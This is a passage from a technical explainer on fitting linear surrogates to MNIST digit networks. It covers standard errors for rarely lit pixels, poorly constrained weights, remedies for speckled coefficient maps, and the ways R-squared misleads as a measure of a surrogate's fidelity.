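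All of this assumes that the images are a sample from a larger population. If an analyst wants to describe the network's behaviour only on these 60,000 images, refitting always gives the same coefficients, so there is no sampling error. *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors* (2026) makes the more general point that robust standard errors, described below, are right in large samples when the inputs are random but can be too large when the inputs are fixed. The paper also cites the statistician David Freedman's objection that a good standard error doesn't make the coefficient itself meaningful. For a surrogate, the standard error shows only how precisely the images determine the best linear coefficient.

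### Robust and bootstrap errors

The textbook formula uses one residual variance for all images, which is a poor assumption for edge pixels. Ink usually reaches the border only when a digit is unusually large, slanted or badly centred, and the surrogate may well fit such digits worse than others. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 5 in the six images that light the edge pixel, and 2 overall. The correct standard error is then 5 / √(6 × 0.25) = 4.1, but the textbook formula gives 1.6.

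White (1980), in *A Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator and a Direct Test for Heteroskedasticity*, introduced a standard error that allows the size of the residuals to vary from case to case without a model of how it varies. For one coefficient it is

robust variance = (sum over images of residual² × adjusted pixel²) / (sum over images of adjusted pixel²)²

Each squared residual is a very rough estimate of the variance for its own image. According to MacKinnon's *Thirty Years of Heteroskedasticity-Robust Inference* (2011), econometricians had long believed they needed a good estimate for every case, and White's key contribution was to show that a good average of these estimates is enough. White also proved, in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980), that the formula works when the true response is nonlinear. Buja and colleagues stress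 this less familiar result, which is the one that matters for a noise-free network.

In the first sample of six images above, subtracting the fitted contribution of 1 leaves residuals of 2, −2, 1, 3, −3 and −1, whose squares sum to 28. The robust variance is 28 × 0.25 / 1.5² = 3.1, so the standard error is 1.8, almost as large as the coefficient of 2.

Within one regression, the robust standard error can be larger than the textbook one for some coefficients and smaller for others. Buja and colleagues used data on 505 census tracts in Los Angeles to predict the number of homeless people in each. The robust standard error was 42% smaller than the textbook one for median income and 84% larger for the share of industrial property. *When Does Heteroskedasticity Matter?* (2026) attributes such differences to whether the regression's errors vary most in the cases that carry the most information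 about that coefficient. For an edge pixel, almost all of that information comes from the few images in which the pixel is lit.

The factor by which the textbook standard error can be too small is limited, but the limit is much higher for the edge pixel than for the central one. The ratio of the robust variance to the textbook variance is at most the pixel's largest squared deviation from its mean, divided by its variance. For the central pixel this bound is less than 1 / 0.19, so the textbook standard error is too small by a factor of at most 2.3. For the edge pixel the bound is 0.25 / 0.000025 = 10,000, so the textbook standard error could be too small by a factor of up to 100. Buja and colleagues made the two kinds of standard error nearly agree in the Los Angeles data by transforming the inputs to spread them evenly over a fixed range. That won't help with a pixel that is dark in 59,994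 of 60,000 images, because no transformation can spread out identical values.

The bootstrap is an alternative to White's formula. The analyst draws 60,000 images at random from the original 60,000, with repeats allowed, refits the surrogate, and does this several hundred times. The spread of each coefficient over the refits estimates its standard error. Each image has to keep its own score when it is drawn. Another common version shuffles the residuals among the images, which treats the nonlinear part of the score as if it were random noise that could have occurred on any image. Buja and colleagues show that White's formula is a limiting case of the version that resamples whole cases, and in the Los Angeles data the standard errors from the two methods agreed to within 6%.

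### Where robust errors fail too

White's method works by averaging, and there is little to average when a pixel is lit in six images and nothing when it is lit in one. In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) study the same problem in experiments where only a few people or places receive a treatment. Comparing treated with untreated cases is a regression on a single on/off input, like a pixel that is lit in a few images. They simulated 100 untreated cases and between one and five treated ones, all drawn from the same normal distribution, so the treatment had no effect. A test at the 5% level should then give a false positive 5% of the time.

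| Treated cases | True variance / average robust estimate | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 22% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 16% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 15% |

When only one image lights a pixel (one "treated case"), that image's residual is zero, so the robust formula gives the least certain coefficient one of the smallest standard errors. Alvarez and colleagues emphasise that the number of treated cases matters, not their share of the total, so adding 100,000 images that leave the edge pixel dark would not help.

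The textbook standard error does better in this simulation, even with a single treated case, because it estimates the residual variance from the untreated cases, which had the same spread. In the example with a coefficient of 20, it gives 2 / 0.2 = 10, which is at least a warning that the coefficient is imprecise. But if the one image that lights the pixel is unusual, as is likely for a pixel at the edge, this variance estimate is too small.

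Corrected versions of White's formula enlarge the residuals of influential images. The correction depends on leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly an image's own score affects its prediction. In the example with six lit images, the edge pixel alone gives each of them a leverage of about 1/6. One version, HC3, divides each residual by one minus the leverage, which raises the standard error from 1.8 to 2.1. If only one image lights a pixel, that image has a leverage of 1 and a residual of 0, so the correction divides zero by zero. *From Replications to Revelations* (2024) finds that one widely used R package returns no number in this case, while Stata appears to return a result that depends on rounding errors.

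The bootstrap also fails when only one image lights a pixel, but the failure is harder to notice. The bootstrap standard error is always about half the coefficient, whatever the real uncertainty. The image is missing from about 37% of the resampled datasets, and in those the minimum-norm solution gives the pixel a coefficient of 0. In the other 63%, the coefficient is close to its original value. The standard deviation over the resamples is therefore about 9.6 for a coefficient of 20 and about 0.96 for a coefficient of 2.

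When the dataset is small, robust standard errors can be unreliable for central pixels as well as for those at the edge. *Heteroskedasticity-robust inference in linear regression models with many covariates* (2018) explains that White's estimate of these errors becomes unreliable unless there are few inputs compared with cases. A surrogate has 785 coefficients, including the intercept, which is 1.3% of the number of images in a dataset of 60,000 but 39% in a dataset of 2,000.

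### Weights that training barely constrains

The explanation so far holds even if the network responds sensibly to pixels at the edge of the image. The network may not, because training adjusts a first-layer weight in proportion to its pixel's brightness, so images where that pixel is dark leave the weight unchanged.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study inputs that never vary in the training data. The weights from these inputs keep their random starting values, so the trained network's response to them is also random. Their network has one hidden ReLU layer of m units, output weights fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and first-layer weights that start with a variance of one over the number of inputs. With 784 pixels and half the hidden units on, the slope of the score at an always-blank pixel has a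 standard deviation of √(0.5 / 784), or about 0.025. Lighting one such pixel would barely change the logits, which are several units in size. Altering many unused directions together can have a larger effect, and Melamed and colleagues prove that a small change of this kind can reverse the network's answer if there are enough such directions compared with hidden units.

Leftover starting weights of this size cannot explain very large values at the edge. Pixels that only a few images light can end up with larger weights, because those images may be the hardest to classify. An image that the network classifies confidently produces almost no training signal, but a misclassified one produces a strong signal at every pass through the data. If a misclassified image is one of six with ink at some edge pixel, increasing that pixel's weight can correct the error while affecting almost no other images.

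The best evidence that this happens on MNIST comes from bilinear networks, in which each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the pixels instead of applying a ReLU. Each logit is a weighted sum of products of pairs of pixels, which standard matrix algebra splits exactly into contributions from image-shaped maps called eigenvectors. Each map contributes the square of its dot product with the input, times a constant. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, found that without regularisation these maps were noisy and had large values at the periphery, where pixels are rarely lit. They suggest that the network had overfitted to outlier images. The maps are computed from the network's weights, not from a regression on images, so a shortage of images in a surrogate's fit can't explain the edge values.

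Training with random noise added to the inputs of every layer removed the edge values, and test accuracy rose slightly, from 98.05% to 98.34%. A longer study by the same group, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried other common measures:

| Change to training | Effect on the maps |
|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise on every input pixel | Removes the focus on outlying pixels |
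| Smooth, spatially correlated noise | Does not fix the overfitting |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network | Little effect |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step | Fewer important maps, but their appearance changes little |
| Blurring or rotating the images | Overfitted edge pixels remain, in smoother form |
| Shifting the digits by up to 7 pixels | Overfitted patches remain, in smoother form |

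A calculation for a linear score suggests why independent noise works. Adding noise of variance s² to every pixel increases the expected squared error by s² times the sum of the squared coefficients, which is the ridge penalty with λ = s². A weight on a pixel that is nearly always dark has no effect on most images without noise, but adds random error to all of them once noise is added. This is only an analogy for the bilinear networks, which are neither linear nor trained on squared error.

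In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, weight decay multiplies an unused weight by the same factor at every step, and nothing pushes it back up. If the factor is 0.999, only 5% of the starting value is left after 3,000 steps. This fits the finding of Pearce and colleagues, in their shorter study, that weight decay reduced the fine-grained noise in the maps. They credit the noisy training with removing the large edge values, so the networks had probably learned those values from rare images. Rarity may not be the whole cause, though, because the shifted digits are harder to explain when shifting should light the edge pixels far more often.

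These results are for bilinear networks, and ReLU networks could differ in degree. The scikit-learn tutorial offers similar rules of thumb for the first-layer weights of its ReLU network. It says the network may never have used weights that look unstructured, and that very large weights may mean too little regularisation or too high a learning rate. It adds that longer training would make the weight maps look much smoother.

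### Finding out which it is

Three checks together can usually separate an error in the surrogate from an oddity in the network.

The analyst can refit the surrogate on new images without changing the network. The simplest way is to split the 60,000 images in half. The edge pixel would be lit in about three images in each half, so its coefficient would have a standard error of 2.3 in each fit, and sampling error alone would produce a root-mean-square difference of about 3.3 between the two coefficients. A coefficient that keeps its sign and size over several splits is not sampling error.

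The analyst can measure the pixel's effect on the network directly, without a regression, by taking a thousand images in which the pixel is dark, setting it to 0.5 in each, and recording how much the logit changes. The result is very precise because each image is compared with itself. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.016, a hundredth of the regression's. However, a lone lit dot at the border doesn't occur in handwriting, so it is useful to repeat the test with a short run of neighbouring pixels lit, as in a real stroke.

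The last check is to retrain the network from several random starting points and repeat the switching test on each retrained network. Comparing only their coefficient maps is a mistake because, if the analyst fits all the surrogates to the same images, the same six images determine the edge pixel's coefficient each time. If the networks respond to those images in similar ways, their coefficients will share the same sampling error.

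| Coefficient after refitting | Logit when the pixel is switched on | Same test on retrained networks | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Hardly moves | Not needed | Sampling error in the surrogate |
| Stays | Hardly moves | Not needed | The pixel stands in for a nonlinear response to other pixels |
| Stays or changes | Moves clearly | Results disagree | Weights that training barely constrained |
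| Stays or changes | Moves clearly | Results agree | A response learned from the data |

In the last two rows, a coefficient that changes after refitting means that sampling error is present as well.

Pearce and colleagues ran a version of the switching test. They built a mask from the weights of an unregularised bilinear network, restricted it to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images, and added it to test digits. The mask lowered the network's accuracy more than randomly rearranged masks did, and the network more often gave the answer the mask was designed to produce, so the network really was sensitive to those edge pixels.

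They also found that the most important maps had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs, where 1 means identical up to scale. Even at 0.9, each map has 19% of its squared size in a component that the other lacks, so the speckle at the edge could easily differ from run to run.

For networks with a single ReLU layer, one can also compare the fitted map with the closed-form surrogate of Belrose and Rigg. The single-Gaussian version of that surrogate never divides by a rarely lit pixel's tiny variance, so speckle that appears only in the fitted map is probably due to the fit.

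### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is masking, which drops every pixel lit in fewer than a chosen number of images. With a residual standard deviation of 2 and a brightness of 0.5 when lit, a coefficient's standard error is 4 divided by the square root of the number of images in which the pixel is lit. A pixel lit in 600 images, the threshold that Boyd and Vandenberghe used, has a standard error of 0.16, and reducing that to 0.1 would require 1,600 images. However, any real response to ink at the dropped pixels disappears from the map or shifts to the coefficients of neighbours that tend to be lit with them. Masking also hides the unconstrained weights, which an analyst concerned about the network's behaviour on unusual images would want to see.

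Ridge regression removes most of the speckle without a hard cut-off. With λ = 0.001 and uncorrelated pixels, the central pixel keeps 99.5% of its coefficient and the edge pixel keeps 2.4%. The edge pixel's standard error falls from 1.6 to 0.04, but a genuine coefficient of 5 would also shrink to 0.12. The amount of shrinkage depends on how much a pixel varies, not on whether its coefficient is real, so a pale edge on a ridge map is not evidence that edge pixels have no effect on the network's output. Robust standard errors for ridge coefficients don't reveal this problem, because they measure the remaining scatter and not the shrinkage.

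Smoothing replaces each coefficient with the average over its neighbourhood. Averaging over a block of 3 by 3 pixels shrinks independent errors to a third, and the opposite errors of correlated neighbours largely cancel. But smoothing also blurs real contrasts between adjacent pixels, such as the line between a stroke and the gap beside it. An isolated coefficient of 20 becomes a patch of nine pixels with coefficients of about 2.2, which looks more like a feature than the original dot. The smoothed map is no longer the least-squares surrogate, so its predictions and R-squared must be recomputed.

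The analyst can instead fit the surrogate to a smaller number of principal components, the patterns of joint variation that account for most of the differences between images. Melamed and colleagues report that 86 components capture 90% of the variance in MNIST and 153 capture 95%. Rarely lit pixels contribute almost nothing to these components, so their coefficients stay small. However, the surrogate cannot represent the network's response to anything outside the chosen components, even if that response is strong. And because the components are built from strokes, a coefficient map made from 86 of them will tend to look smooth and digit-like even if the network's real response is neither.

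A map of standard errors beside the coefficient map, on the same grid, shows the reader which coefficients to ignore without changing them. Some analysts prefer to blank out every coefficient smaller than twice its standard error. With more than 700 pixels, about 35 would pass that test by chance even if all the true coefficients were zero. Robust standard errors also make pixels lit in only one image look highly reliable, so the analyst also needs to set a minimum number of images in which a pixel must be lit.

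Only adding more images reduces sampling error without distorting or discarding coefficients. Usable images are easier to obtain for a surrogate than for a classifier, because the network supplies the scores and the images need no labels. However, more handwriting like MNIST's would light the edge pixels just as rarely. Shifting digits towards the border would light those pixels more often, but it would change the population that the coefficients describe.

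None of these steps alters the network. If the switching test shows that the network's sensitivity to edge pixels is real, training another network with input noise may produce a cleaner map, but that map explains the new network, not the original. R-squared helps little in choosing among the remedies, because pixels that are almost always dark hardly affect it.

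## What R-squared measures and where it misleads

An R-squared of 0.9 means that, over a stated set of images, a surrogate's mean squared error is a tenth of the variance of the network's output. R-squared depends on the set of images, because both quantities are averages over it, and on the choice of output, because a raw logit and a mean-subtracted logit have different variances.

When an analyst fits a surrogate by least squares and measures R-squared on the same images, the variance of the output splits exactly into two parts:

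variance of the output = variance of the predictions + mean squared residual

In the earlier example with four images and the pixels P and Q, the scores have a variance of 6, the predictions have a variance of 5 and the mean squared residual is 1. R-squared is therefore 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Dividing the variance of the predictions by the variance of the scores gives the same value, 5/6, and so does squaring the correlation between predictions and scores. *F-Tests, R2, and Other Distractions* (Shalizi, 2015) shows that these three formulas always agree for a linear model fitted by least squares.

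They disagree for other fits. The ridge surrogate for the same four images, with coefficients of 2 and 2, predicts scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5.

| Formula | Least squares | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − mean squared residual / variance of output | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Variance of predictions / variance of output | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Squared correlation | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The two formulas can also disagree on new images. If the network's scores for three new images are 0, 2 and 4 and every prediction is 2 too high, the squared correlation is 1, but the first formula gives −0.5. The first formula is the right one for a surrogate because it counts errors of offset and scale.

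People often call R-squared the share of variance "explained". In the blog post *Of Variance Explained; or, Chronicles of Deaths Smoothed* (2012), Shalizi objects to this word and prefers to say that the predictions "retained" the variance. Shalizi fits a smooth curve to Chicago's daily death counts, with the date as the only input, and gets an R-squared of about a third, although the date doesn't explain why anyone died. The difference matters for coefficient maps. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, A and B, with a correlation of 0.9, one of the networks had the logit 5A. A surrogate with only B as its input would retain 0.9² = 81% of that logit's variance, even though the network ignores B.

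### The same network on different images

The network that outputs 1 only when two independent pixels are both lit shows how much R-squared depends on the data. If each pixel is lit with probability p, the output is 1 with probability p², so its variance is p²(1 − p²). The surrogate's two coefficients are both p, as shown earlier, and each pixel has a variance of p(1 − p). The predictions therefore have a variance of 2 × p² × p(1 − p), and

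R-squared = 2p³(1 − p) / (p²(1 − p²)) = 2p / (1 + p)

| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the output | 0.0099 | 0.1875 | 0.1539 |
| Mean squared residual | 0.0081 | 0.0625 | 0.0081 |
| R-squared | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

R-squared is 0.18 at p = 0.1 and 0.95 at p = 0.9, although the mean squared residual is the same. The difference comes entirely from the variance of the output, which is larger at p = 0.9. At p = 0.5, the mean squared residual is almost eight times as large as at p = 0.1, but R-squared is still much higher.

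Shalizi makes the general point with a straight line that is exactly right. If the line has slope b, the input has variance v and the noise around the line has variance s, then

R-squared = b²v / (b²v + s)

R-squared goes to 0 as the inputs bunch together and to 1 as they spread out, even if the line and the size of its errors stay the same. Shalizi concludes that R-squared can't be compared across datasets and that mean squared error is a better measure of how good the predictions are.

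When the true relationship is curved, a line can have a high R-squared and still be wrong almost everywhere. In *The Truth about Linear Regression*, Shalizi (2024) draws points from a square-root curve with a little added noise and fits lines to different samples. R-squared is 0.92 for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, 0.70 for inputs clustered around 0.5 and 0.77 for inputs from 2 to 3. Fitting all the points together gives 0.96, although that line doesn't approximate the curve well anywhere in particular. A network's output has no noise, so these exact figures don't carry over to it. Without noise, the line for inputs from 2 to 3 would have an R-squared above 0.999, because the curve is nearly straight there.

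An example from the 2015 notes fits a line to the curve (x − 1)², with inputs drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. The line rises throughout and has an R-squared of 0.745, but the curve falls until x reaches 1, so the line slopes the wrong way for the 39% or so of inputs below 1. A pixel's coefficient could likewise have the wrong sign for a large minority of images, even in a surrogate with a fairly high R-squared.

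R-squared also depends on which output the surrogate is fitted to. Suppose a mean-subtracted logit has a variance of 10 and its surrogate has a mean squared error of 4, so R-squared is 0.6. Suppose the raw logit also contains a part that is the same for all ten digits and so doesn't affect which digit the network picks. If this part is linear in the pixels, is uncorrelated with the mean-subtracted logit and has a variance of 30, a surrogate of the raw logit reproduces it exactly. The mean squared error is still 4, but the variance is now 40, so the shared part alone raises R-squared to 0.9.

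Shalizi considers R-squared fair for only one kind of comparison, between different models of the same response on the same data, where it ranks the models in the same order as mean squared error. An analyst can use it to compare a plain surrogate with a ridge surrogate of the same logit. It is much less useful for deciding whether a network is "more linear" for 1s than for 8s, since the two logits may vary by different amounts.

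### Variance between digits and within them

On MNIST, much of a logit's variance is likely to come from the difference between its own digit and the other nine. Assume that the logit for 3 averages 10 on images of 3s and −2 on each of the other digits, that its variance is 4 within every digit, and that a tenth of the images are 3s. The overall mean is −0.8, and

variance between digits = 0.1 × 10.8² + 0.9 × 1.2² = 12.96

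total variance = 12.96 + 4 = 16.96

A rule that outputs 10 for every 3 and −2 for every other image has an R-squared of 12.96 / 16.96 = 0.76. Its output is the same for a neat 3 and a barely legible one, so it doesn't show why the network scores one 3 higher than another.

The remedy is to divide by the variance within digits instead:

R-squared within digits = 1 − (mean squared residual) / (average variance of the output within a digit)

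With the assumed logit, the two measures compare as follows.

| Overall R-squared | Mean squared residual | R-squared within digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.09 | −0.27 |
| 0.76 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

A surrogate with an overall R-squared of 0.70 does worse here than the rule with only two possible outputs. This can easily happen because a linear surrogate doesn't have the digit's label as an input. It has to separate the digits with its pixel coefficients, and they also make its predictions vary among images of the same digit, whether or not the network's output varies.

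The earlier example of a pixel with a mean brightness of 0.2 in one digit and 0.8 in another is an extreme case. The surrogate has a coefficient of 9.7 and an R-squared of 0.97. But within each digit the network's output is nearly constant, while the surrogate's predictions have a standard deviation of 9.7 × 0.05, or about 0.5.

R-squared is best computed separately on the held-out images of each digit, without refitting the surrogate, and reported with the mean residual for that digit. Suppose the network's output has a variance of 4 among the 3s, and the surrogate's predictions for them are too low by 2 on average, with a residual variance of 1. The mean squared residual is 2² + 1 = 5, so R-squared among the 3s is 1 − 5/4 = −0.25. Correcting the offset would raise it to 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A reader who saw only the −0.25 would not know that the surrogate follows the differences between one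 3 and another quite well.

Fitting a new surrogate to the images of a single digit answers the different question of how close to linear the network is among those images. It also produces a different coefficient map, based on only about 6,000 training images. The overall R-squared remains relevant to an analyst who wants to know what separates 3s from other digits, but explaining why the network scores one 3 higher than another requires the R-squared values within digits.

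### Where the errors fall

The images can be divided into regions by digit or in other ways. The overall squared error is the average of the errors in each region, weighted by the region's share of the images, so a surrogate can fail badly in a small region without lowering its R-squared much.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how well surrogates fit a small network that classified points in a plane. Burger picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided and fitted a logistic surrogate around each one, using 3,000 randomly shifted copies of the point. Burger then tested the fit on another 4,500 copies, using a version of R-squared whose baseline was the network's mean output on the fitting copies instead of the test copies. This score averaged 0.74 over the whole neighbourhoods but only 0.26 close to the points being explained.

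Only 4.3% of the test copies were that close, and 78% fell in the outermost region, where the surrogates did best. The squared error was 0.109 near the explained points, about twice the overall error of 0.054, so smaller variance there can't be the only reason for the drop in R-squared. Burger's surrogates are local and logistic, with two inputs instead of 784, but the weighting works the same way for a digit surrogate. Images that the network finds hard to tell apart are a small part of MNIST, so a surrogate could fit them poorly and still have a good overall R-squared.

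Surrogates in physics can also have a high overall R-squared but fit less well for some inputs. *Surrogate Models studies for laser-plasma accelerator electron source design through numerical optimisation* (2024) tested three kinds of model trained to imitate simulations of an electron source. R-squared on 3,700 test points was above 0.9, but it fell significantly where training points were sparse. At least 30% of the input range had too few training points to be confident that R-squared would reach 0.9 there.

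A theorem in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which is about using surrogates to choose designs, takes this to the limit. Half of N candidates have a true value of 1 and half have a true value of 0. The surrogate is exactly right on all of them except one of the zeros, for which it predicts 1 + β, where β is any positive number. The total squared deviation of the true values from their mean is N/4, so

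R-squared = 1 − 4(1 + β)² / N

With 10,000 candidates and β = 0.5, R-squared is 0.9991, yet the surrogate's top choice is one of the worst candidates. An analyst who used such a surrogate to look for the image with the highest logit would be misled. The theorem also covers the reverse case, where the surrogate's R-squared is very low but its top choice is correct. If two candidates have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 11, R-squared is −199, but the surrogate still picks the better one.

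Listing the images with the largest residuals is an easy check on a digit surrogate. R-squared and mean squared error are also worth reporting for images where the network's top two logits are close, if those images prompted the analysis.

### More pixels, higher R-squared

Adding a pixel to a least-squares fit can never lower R-squared on the fitting images, because the fit could give the new pixel a coefficient of zero. R-squared nearly always rises a little, even if the pixel has nothing to do with the output.

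Even if the scores are random and unrelated to the images, a linear fit has a positive expected R-squared on the images used to fit it. About 717 of the 784 pixels are lit at least once in the MNIST training set. If none of them is a linear combination of the others, the expected R-squared on n fitting images is 717 / (n − 1), which is about 0.01 for 60,000 images and 0.72 for 1,000. This is because n centred scores can vary in n − 1 independent directions, random scores have the same variance on average in each direction, and each pixel lets the fit match one direction exactly.

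The nonlinear part of a real network's output, which the surrogate misses, behaves much like noise. The next table adds a logit for which the best possible linear surrogate has an R-squared of 0.6. The nonlinear part is modeled as random noise of constant size and, for the last column, the pixels are modeled as Gaussian.

| Images used in the fit | Pure noise, fitting images | Real logit, fitting images | Real logit, new images |
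|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.89 | −0.42 |
| 2,000 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With 1,000 images, the surrogate closely fits the images used to determine its coefficients but predicts new ones worse than the average output would. The true figures would differ somewhat, because more pixels would be blank in every image of a 1,000-image sample and the fit would have fewer than 717 coefficients. With all 60,000 images, R-squared is negligibly inflated for a surrogate of the whole dataset. The inflation is larger for a surrogate of one digit, because fitting 717 coefficients to pure noise on 6,000 images gives an R-squared of 0.12.

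Many statistics programs also report an adjusted R-squared, which corrects for the number of inputs:

adjusted R-squared = 1 − (1 − R-squared) × (n − 1) / (n − number of pixels − 1)

For the surrogate fitted to 1,000 images, the adjustment lowers R-squared from 0.89 to 0.60. The adjusted value is a good estimate of what the best linear surrogate could achieve, but the fitted surrogate, whose coefficients the map shows, has an R-squared of −0.42 on new images. Shalizi adds that the adjustment does not correct R-squared's other faults, such as its dependence on the spread of the inputs.

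The safe procedure is to compute R-squared on images that were not used to fit the surrogate. *SAILS* (2026), which uses smooth curves as surrogates to find interactions between inputs, reports values of at least 0.999 on the fitting data and warns that such scores can't show whether the surrogate has overfitted. An analyst who tries several ridge penalties or masking thresholds should choose among them on a third set of images, because choosing on the test images would favour settings that happen to suit those images.

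### Rarely lit pixels hardly count

Even on held-out images, R-squared is a poor check on the coefficients of rarely lit pixels. If a pixel is uncorrelated with the others, it contributes its squared coefficient times its variance to the variance of the predictions. The edge pixel from the previous section has a variance of 0.000025. A coefficient of 1.6, equal to its standard error, contributes

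1.6² × 0.000025 = 0.000064

The assumed logit for 3 has a variance of 16.96, so the edge pixel accounts for about four millionths of it. The same coefficient on a central pixel with a variance of 0.19 would contribute 0.49, or 2.9% of the total. Even 200 independent edge pixels with coefficients of this size would together contribute less than 0.1%. The edge pixel would need a coefficient of about 82 to contribute 1% alone.

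A coefficient map covered in speckle can therefore have almost the same R-squared as the same map with its border masked. Comparing R-squared values can't detect a real response either. If the network's logit truly rose by 10 whenever the edge pixel was half lit, leaving that pixel out of the surrogate would lower R-squared by only about 0.0006, even though the response could change the network's answer on every image that lights the pixel.

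Coefficients can also shift without much effect on the fit when inputs are common but correlated. Burger used local linear surrogates to explain 250 predictions of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on census records with six features. Each surrogate was fitted to records resembling the one being explained. Drawing a fresh sample of records from the same pool changed which feature had the largest coefficient in 8% of cases. Shuffling each feature separately, which breaks the correlations between features, changed it in 20%. The mean squared disagreement with the forest on held-out records stayed almost the same, at 0.0064 with the original and redrawn samples and 0.0066 after shuffling. With hundreds of correlated pixels instead of six features, more coefficient maps can fit about equally well.

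### Fidelity is not accuracy

R-squared measures how closely the surrogate matches the network's outputs, not the correct labels. A network without ReLU units is linear, so its surrogate has an R-squared of 1 even if the network classifies digits badly.

Eshbaugh's paper at ICLR 2026 shows how far fidelity and accuracy can diverge. The network for the insurance costs mentioned earlier had two hidden ReLU layers, of 32 and 16 units, and the surrogate matched it with an R-squared of 0.92.

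| Model | R-squared against the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh concludes that the surrogate missed the part of the network's output that made the network better than a linear model. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because least squares on the true costs gives the linear model with the smallest squared error on any one dataset, and no linear surrogate can do better, however good the network is. The network's advantage over the least-squares model is 9% of the variance of the costs, and a surrogate that misses 8% of the variance of the network's output can lose all of that advantage.

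The figure of 0.67 is harder to explain. If all the fits and tests used the same data, the surrogate's extra error compared with the linear model would equal the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. The extra error is 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variance, and the network's entire error is 0.13, so a linear correction would remove about 85% of the network's error. That would be strange for a well-trained network. Differences between the fitting and test data could explain some of the gap, but its size deserves caution. The distinction between fidelity and accuracy doesn't depend on this figure.

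Eshbaugh's other real dataset contains house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested the network and its surrogate on that range and on the lowest and highest 10%.

| Income group | R-squared of surrogate against network | Network's typical error in price | Surrogate's typical error in price |
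|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. Fidelity, measured by R-squared against the network, was about the same in the middle and highest groups, even though the surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle group and better than it in the highest.

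Eshbaugh says R-squared drops to 0.289 among low-income homes because the network behaves highly nonlinearly there. That may be right, but R-squared would also fall if the network's predictions varied less among those homes while the surrogate's errors stayed the same size. Reporting the mean squared difference between surrogate and network for each group alongside R-squared would distinguish the two explanations.

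Both tasks involve predicting a single number from a few features, so the results don't show how large these gaps are for digit images. Similar gaps could well occur there, because a good network beats a linear classifier on only a small minority of images, and a surrogate could miss what the network does on them and still have a high R-squared. An analyst with surrogates for all ten logits can check this by taking the digit with the highest predicted logit for each image and counting how often it matches the network's answer and how often it matches the label.

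### How high is high enough

Nobody has established how high R-squared must be for a surrogate to be close enough to its network. Burger also finds no universal threshold, because the acceptable error depends on what the explanation is for.

One way to set a standard is to compare the surrogate with something people already use. *Petal-X* (2024) built linear surrogates of a model that predicts the risk of heart disease, so that doctors could show patients how each factor contributes. It judged the surrogates faithful enough by comparing them with the printed charts that already approximate the same model. It used a rank correlation, which depends only on whether the surrogate puts patients in the same order as the original model. For a digit network, the natural benchmark is the two-valued rule above, which reached 0.76 without using any detail of the handwriting.

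An analyst can also judge R-squared by the size of the errors it leaves. When the residuals average zero, their standard deviation is the standard deviation of the output times √(1 − R-squared). An R-squared of 0.9 therefore leaves residuals with 32% of the output's standard deviation, and 0.99 still leaves 10%. For the assumed logit for 3, whose standard deviation is 4.1, those are errors of about 1.3 and 0.4. To explain decisions that depend on half a unit, the analyst needs an R-squared above 0.985 for the typical error to be that small.

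A held-out R-squared limits how many of the images it covers can have large residuals. When R-squared is 0.95, the assumed logit has a mean squared residual of 0.85. A residual of 3 or more contributes at least 9 to the total squared error, so at most 0.85 / 9, or 9.4%, of those images can have one, whatever the distribution of the residuals. If the fit used plenty of images, a low R-squared shows that no other coefficient map would reproduce the logit much better on images of that kind, because least squares finds the best linear surrogate.

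An R-squared of 1 shows only that the linear surrogate matches the network on the inputs tested. In the one-pixel network described earlier, the logit is 2 plus 12 times max(0, brightness − 0.5). If every test image had a brightness of 0 or 1, the logits would be 2 and 8, and the line 2 + 6 × brightness would fit them exactly. But at a brightness of 0.5, the line predicts 5 when the network's logit is 2.

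## How much of a trained digit network is linear

R-squared compares a surrogate with the network's scores, while an earlier measure of a network's linearity uses only its final answers. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for, and tracked this figure through training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of images.

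### Success that a linear classifier accounts for

The measure uses mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If a task has two equally common labels, a classifier that is always right reveals 1 bit about the label, and one that guesses reveals 0. Nakkiran and colleagues define

performance correlation = (information the network's answer gives about the label) − (information it gives to someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer)

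Dividing this by the first term gives the share of the network's success that the linear classifier accounts for. The share is 1 if the network's answer adds nothing to the linear classifier's answer.

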